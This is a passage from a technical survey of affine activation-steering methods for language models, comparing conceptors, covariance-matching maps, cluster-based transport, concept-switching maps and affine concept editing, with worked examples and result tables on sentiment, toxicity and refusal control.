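OR roughly corresponds to merging two datasets, and NOT roughly corresponds to inverting the weights of the principal components. AND follows from these two by De Morgan's law, since "a and b" is equivalent to "not (not a or not b)".

Suppose one conceptor keeps 0.9 of a direction and another keeps 0.5. NOT turns these shares into 0.1 and 0.5. OR keeps 0.91 of the direction and AND keeps 0.47. The operations resemble Boolean logic but don't obey all its rules, because combining a conceptor with itself changes it. A share of 0.5 becomes 0.67 under OR and 0.33 under AND. This happens because OR adds the two second-moment matrices instead of averaging them. *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (2020) proposes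 a weighted average, so that combining a conceptor with itself leaves it unchanged.

### Where the sign of a concept comes from

In the running example, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so μμᵀ is the same for both. Both classes therefore have R = [[6, 4], [4, 5]] and the same conceptor at every aperture. At α = 1, this conceptor moves the means to (0.77, 0.15) and (−0.77, −0.15). Both classes shrink towards the origin, but neither crosses to the other's side. Multiplying by a matrix C can't send both means to the same side, because they are opposite and C(−x) = −Cx.

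Activations in real models often lie far from the origin, and this shared offset can make a conceptor steer towards one class rather than the other. If both classes of the example move up by 3, R becomes [[6, 7], [7, 14]] with the concept and [[6, 1], [1, 14]] without it. The conceptor of the class with the concept now moves the midpoint (0, 3) to (0.38, 2.63), towards its own class. But the other class's conceptor moves it to (0.03, 2.80), slightly away from its own class, because formality makes the two coordinates rise together. The direction of steering therefore depends on where the origin is.

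Centring removes this dependence. One picks a target mean m, computes C from the covariance Σ around it, and uses

x′ = m + C(x − m).

If m is the mean of the class with the concept, this moves the other class's mean by

(I − C)Δμ = α⁻²(Σ + α⁻²I)⁻¹Δμ.

That is the covariance-adjusted direction with a ridge of λ = α⁻². In the example with α = 1, the step is (0.6, −0.4). Sadeghi and Becker found that steering works best with a larger ridge than probing does, which here would mean a smaller aperture. But a smaller aperture also pulls all activations closer to m, which removes more of the differences between texts.

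### Conceptors compared with vectors

Postmus and Abreu (*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, 2024) applied the idea to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and the larger GPT-NeoX. They collected activations from prompts that demonstrate a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then steered the model on a new word without demonstrations, either by adding the average activation or by multiplying by a conceptor, x′ = βCx. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent at the best layer and settings for each method. "Centred" means they first subtracted a general average.

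| Task | Vector | Centred vector | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Capitalising words | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.9 |

The centred vector is the fairer baseline because it resembles a mean difference. Centring the vector closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between the plain vector and the conceptor. When a task combined two functions, joining their conceptors with AND worked better than averaging their vectors. Postmus and Abreu left the effect of steering on the model's other abilities for later work.

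In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. To fit each conceptor, they pooled 100 pairs of sentences from opposite poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, into one matrix. The table gives the share of 500 new prompts on which the steered answer scored higher on the target concept than the unsteered one.

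| Concept | Model | Conceptor | Difference from neutral | Average added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Political leaning | Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Political leaning | Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Depression | Gemma-2-2B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Depression | Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

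With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the advantage is clear for sentiment and for political leaning in the larger model, but not for the rest. The baselines are also weaker than they might seem, because the "difference from neutral" subtracts the average of random sentences from the average over both poles and so leaves out most of the contrast between them. The table doesn't include the ordinary mean difference between positive and negative texts.

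A conceptor computed from examples of both poles of a concept can't steer toward a chosen pole. On multiple-choice questions about politics, steering with such a conceptor raised the probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80. The unsteered model already chose those answers 70% of the time, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the conceptor as amplifying that tendency. Multiplying by a conceptor moves x and −x in opposite directions, while adding a vector moves both the same way. This counts against the researchers' claim that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding a vector can, which they base on the mean difference being among the conceptor's main directions.

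The side effects depend on how one applies the conceptor. Replacement uses x′ = βCx, while interpolation keeps part of the original activation, with x′ = (1 − β)x + βCx. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if its answers averaged more than twice the usual length, which mostly meant repetitive or incoherent text. Interpolation was degenerate in 13% of settings, the difference from neutral in 30%, replacement in 38%, and adding the average in 58%. But interpolation also had a weaker typical effect than replacement, with a median win rate of 0.40 for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.52. The researchers did not compare the methods at equal effect, and the percentages depend on which steering strengths they tried.

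The small sample may contribute to the degenerate outputs. When R is computed from 200 sentences, its rank is at most 200, so C deletes every direction outside the span of their activations. In Gemma-2-2B at α = 10, the fractions that the conceptor keeps along each direction sum to between 196 and 198, depending on the concept. The conceptor is therefore almost a hard projection onto the span of the 200 training activations, and it discards more than 2,000 of the model's 2,304 dimensions for every concept.

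The Boolean operations had modest but sensible effects. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions whose options matched both of two concepts, one of them, or neither. The conceptors for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlap substantially, and combining them with AND raised the probability of the option matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. Combining the abortion conceptor with NOT LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. AND is less useful when two concepts have little in common, because it keeps few directions. For political leaning and sentiment, it raised the probability of the option matching both from 0.26 to 0.32 but did not make the model choose that option more often.

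### Does the matrix do the work?

A conceptor method usually includes other ingredients, such as a mean and a scaling factor, and these can produce an effect on their own. Razdan and Balamurugan tested this for a map meant to suppress a trait,

x′ = m + β(I − C)(x − m),

where m is the average activation when the trait is present. The map multiplies an activation's distance from m along each eigenvector by β/(1 + α²r). With β = 2 and α = 0.05, this factor was at least 1.66 in every direction for all 21 combinations of model and trait. NOT C on its own would shrink some directions, but the complete map expands them all, roughly doubling each activation's distance from m.

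They then removed the matrix and kept everything else, which gives x′ = m + 2(x − m). Across 480 pairs of answers covering four traits, the average difference in how strongly the answers expressed the trait ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. The matrix changed the wording of 285 of the answers but did not consistently help suppress the traits. If they had compared the conceptor only with the unsteered model, they would have attributed any effect of the doubling to the conceptor.

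This result applies to a setting in which the matrix hardly matters, since its contribution was only 0.1–7.8% as large as the step the map makes without it. At an aperture of α = 2, the contribution would be 53–130% as large as that step, but Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate answers at that value.

They also confirmed that NOT does not erase a concept, in the sense of leaving it linearly guarded. I − C shrinks directions without deleting any, so a new probe can undo the shrinking by changing its weights. New probes had an average AUROC of 0.928 both before and after the edit. LEACE lowered the AUROC to 0.730 on new data. The AUROC would probably have been closer to 0.5 if LEACE had been fitted on more than 120 examples.

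### Matching the mean and the covariance

An affine map can also be chosen to meet an explicit target. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the change with the smallest mean squared length that gives the activations of one class the mean of the other. Any such change must average Δμ, the difference between the two means. Its mean squared length is ‖Δμ‖² plus its variance, so the smallest change has no variance and adds Δμ to every activation in the class. This justifies ordinary vector steering whatever the covariance is.

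Their second method, MiMiC, also matches the covariance. It uses

T(x) = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2)(Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2).

This A satisfies AΣ₀A = Σ₁, so the steered activations have covariance Σ₁. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If both classes are Gaussian, T is the optimal transport map, which turns the first distribution into the second with the least mean squared movement. QLEACE uses similar maps to move every class to a shared distribution in between.

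When Σ₀ = Σ₁ = Σ, the middle factor is (Σ²)^(1/2) = Σ, so A is the identity and T(x) = x + Δμ. In the running example, the optimal map adds (2, 0). Matching covariances can help only if the classes' covariances differ.

In the earlier variation of the example where formality varies only in texts with the concept, Σ₀ is the identity and Σ₁ = [[9, 8], [8, 9]]. MiMiC stretches deviations along (1, 1) by √17 ≈ 4.12 and leaves those along (1, −1) unchanged. It takes less computation to fit a separate one-dimensional affine map to each coordinate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two methods that do this, AcT and LinEAS. Here each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in texts without the concept and 3 in texts with it, so such a map stretches both coordinates by 3.

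| Original activation | Add Δμ | Match the full covariance | Match each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (5.12, 4.12) | (4, 3) |
| (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (4, −3) |

The coordinate-wise map ignores correlations, and (4, −3) lies at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.24 from the target class's mean. If that class is Gaussian, only about one in 8,000 of its members lies that far from the mean. The full map avoids this problem, but texts without the concept vary along (1, 1) only through noise, and the map amplifies that noise until it looks like a difference in formality.

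Singh and colleagues tested their maps on the same biographies used to evaluate LEACE. A small neural network classified each biography's subject as male or female, and the edit moved the activations classified as male towards the female class. They then trained a classifier to predict professions. The figure before each slash is the gap between the genders in how often the classifier recognised a profession, and the figure after the slash is the classifier's accuracy in percent.

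| Model | No edit | LEACE | Match means | Match means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 / 79.9 | 0.137 / 79.7 | 0.141 / 79.7 | 0.093 / 78.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 / 67.6 | 0.093 / 67.0 | 0.094 / 67.0 | 0.070 / 66.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 / 78.6 | 0.133 / 79.5 | 0.139 / 79.7 | 0.085 / 78.3 |

Matching covariances reduced the gap further than matching means did in all three models, but accuracy was 1.0 to 1.4 points lower. In a similar experiment on dialect and sentiment, matching covariances made no clear difference.

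They also steered GPT-2 large away from generating toxic text, editing only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The toxicity rate fell from 25% to 16% when they matched means and to 9% when they also matched covariances. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with means alone and to 30.7 with covariances as well. Adding a longer vector might also have lowered toxicity further while raising perplexity, and they did not compare the methods at equal perplexity.

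### One displacement for each cluster

Toxic texts include insults, threats and obscenity, which may occupy different regions of activation space. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) extends the transport map to this case with a method called CHaRS. The method divides each class into clusters, uses optimal transport to match source clusters to target clusters, and gives each source cluster its own displacement. It then shifts a new activation by a mixture of these displacements, giving more weight to nearby clusters.

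In principle, each pair of clusters would have its own Gaussian map. Abdullaev and colleagues drop the covariances because estimates of full matrices are noisy and take a lot of computation in so many dimensions. Each pair then contributes only a translation, so the method adapts to an activation's location but not to the shape of its cluster.

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales each coordinate, but it raised perplexity more. In Llama-3-8B, 4.8% of continuations were toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with CHaRS. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 without steering to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with CHaRS. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. In all three models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was slightly lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT.

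These experiments don't show how CHaRS compares with adding the mean difference. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that the two are closely related. Let source cluster i contain a share pᵢ of the points and have centre aᵢ, and let target cluster j contain a share qⱼ and have centre bⱼ. If the plan sends a mass πᵢⱼ from cluster i to cluster j, the displacement of cluster i is

Dᵢ = (Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ)/pᵢ − aᵢ.

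Weighting by cluster size and adding up gives

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ,

which is the difference between the two class means, whatever the plan. CHaRS can therefore differ from vector steering only for activations whose mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

With the default settings, the weights stay close to those sizes. Makarov compared CHaRS with adding the mean difference at every layer, in two models and at two strengths. The methods were equivalent in all eight tests, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

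A sharper version, which used 32 clusters of individual tokens and sent each token mainly to its nearest clusters, did better. At a high steering strength, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean difference in Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% less in Granite-3.1-2B. Its perplexity was somewhat higher than the mean difference's at equal strength, but slightly lower when the mean difference was made strong enough to reach the same toxicity. The gain also appeared when toxicity was measured with two other classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently, because a nearly constant map built from the same clusters still left 14–30% less toxicity than the mean difference.

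### Replacing one concept with another

Vector steering pushes an activation towards a concept regardless of how strongly the activation already expresses it. A switch instead reverses the concept's sign. The usual method subtracts twice the activation's component along Δμ, which reflects the activation through the plane perpendicular to Δμ. Gaintseva and colleagues show that when activations are already white and centred, ordinary directional removal is the same as LEACE, and this reflection is the best affine switch. For other activations, they derive LEACE-Switch, which doubles the change LEACE makes.

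In the running example, the reflection maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂), while LEACE-Switch maps it to (1.6x₂ − x₁, x₂). Both exchange the class means, but the mean squared change is 24 for the reflection and 11.2 for LEACE-Switch. A very formal text without the concept, at (3, 4), has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.89 from its own class mean. The reflection sends it to (−3, 4), which is 5.66 from the other class mean because the two coordinates now have opposite signs. LEACE-Switch sends it to (3.4, 4), which is still 1.89 from the other class mean. After whitening, LEACE-Switch is also a reflection, so it preserves the covariance and every such distance.

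Both methods swap in both directions. If a user wants a model to write about motorcycles instead of horses, they will also turn motorcycles into horses. MidSteer avoids this when the two concepts are not simply opposites. Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances between the activations and the labels of the source and target concepts. For one pair of concepts, MidSteer's map is

x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁)·c₁ᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − μ)/(c₁ᵀΣ_XX⁻¹c₁).

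The affine map measures the source concept with a covariance-adjusted filter, then subtracts that amount of the source pattern c₁ and adds the same amount of the target pattern c₂. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. If c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular after whitening, the filter does not respond to the target pattern, so the map leaves that pattern unchanged.

In the image generator SDXL, all three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, MidSteer left the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" unchanged at 70.7, while the reflection and LEACE-Switch lowered it to about 53.

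In Llama-2-7B-chat, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. The table gives toxicity on provocative prompts, helpfulness, and how well the model still produced text about four unrelated concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each method used a steering strength of 5.

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
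| Reflection | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The plain reflection badly damaged unrelated text, unlike LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, which use the covariance. MidSteer reduced toxicity the most, although none of the methods made the model more helpful. The strengths are not strictly comparable, since a full switch takes a strength of 2 with the plain reflection and LEACE-Switch but 1 with MidSteer. Even so, MidSteer at a strength of 3 lowered toxicity to 0.309, further than LEACE-Switch did at 5.

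### What counts as the absence of a concept

Directional removal sets an activation's component along Δμ to zero, which assumes that zero means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations often lie far from the origin, so zero may be a value the model never produces. If the first coordinate averages 4 in texts with the concept and 2 in texts without it, setting it to 0 puts it 2 below the average for texts without the concept, which is as large as the difference between the two groups.

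Their method, affine concept editing, adds a baseline term. It removes the component along Δμ, replaces it with that of the average activation without the concept, μ₀, and then adds a chosen multiple of Δμ:

x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(μ₀) + aΔμ,

where proj is the orthogonal projection onto Δμ. In the example, a = 0 sets the coordinate to 2 and a = 1 sets it to 4, whatever its value was before. Adding a vector shifts the coordinate by a fixed amount instead, so the result still depends on the prompt.

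Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently across prompts than adding a vector did. In a recurrent model, plain removal produced nonsense, while the version with a baseline produced coherent text. The method doesn't use the covariance. LEACE does, and it removes a concept with the smallest possible edit to the activations. But in preliminary experiments, replacing the method's orthogonal projection with LEACE did not make control more consistent, and in many cases made it worse.

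### Data, running cost and signs of failure

The methods differ greatly in how much they need to estimate and compute. The table counts the multiplications needed to edit one activation.

| Method | Must estimate | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Δμ | Two means | None |
| Affine concept editing | Two means | About 2d |
| LEACE-Switch, or MidSteer for one pair | Means and total covariance | About 2d |
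| CHaRS with k clusters | k centres per class | About 2kd |
| Conceptor | Second-moment matrix | d² |
| MiMiC | Mean and covariance of each class | d² |

For d = 4,096, 2d is about 8,000 and d² is 16.8 million. Storing the full d × d matrix in 32-bit numbers takes 67 MB. Fitting a full matrix took Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues about 30 seconds per concept for Gemma-2-9B.

Getting enough data is the larger obstacle. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 samples to estimate how activations covary with the concepts, and 50,000 to estimate the total covariance, which doesn't require labels. MiMiC, by contrast, needs many labelled examples of each class because it depends on how the two classes' covariances differ. Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions before fitting MiMiC.

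Merging the map into the model's weights sometimes avoids the extra computation at inference. Gaintseva and colleagues edit the output of attention layers, so the map can be merged into the weight matrix that produces this output. Postmus and Abreu suggest merging a conceptor into the query, key and value weights that follow it. In most transformers this would not be equivalent to editing the residual stream, because the stream is normalised before it reaches those weights and also feeds other parts of the model.

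Some failures can be detected from the matrices before the model generates any text. The singular values of A show how much the map stretches or shrinks each direction. If most are close to zero, the map deletes most of the activation, and if all are well above 1, it inflates every deviation, as Razdan and Balamurugan found. If the conceptors for opposite poles of a concept are nearly identical, they can't be used to steer toward one pole rather than the other.

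Other failures appear only in the output. Answers much longer than usual often indicate repetition. Steering should barely change the answers to prompts that already express the target concept, and large changes suggest that the map is swapping concepts in both directions. To test whether the covariance helps, one can replace A with the identity or a multiple of it, keep the same means, and compare the answers at settings where the side effects are equal.
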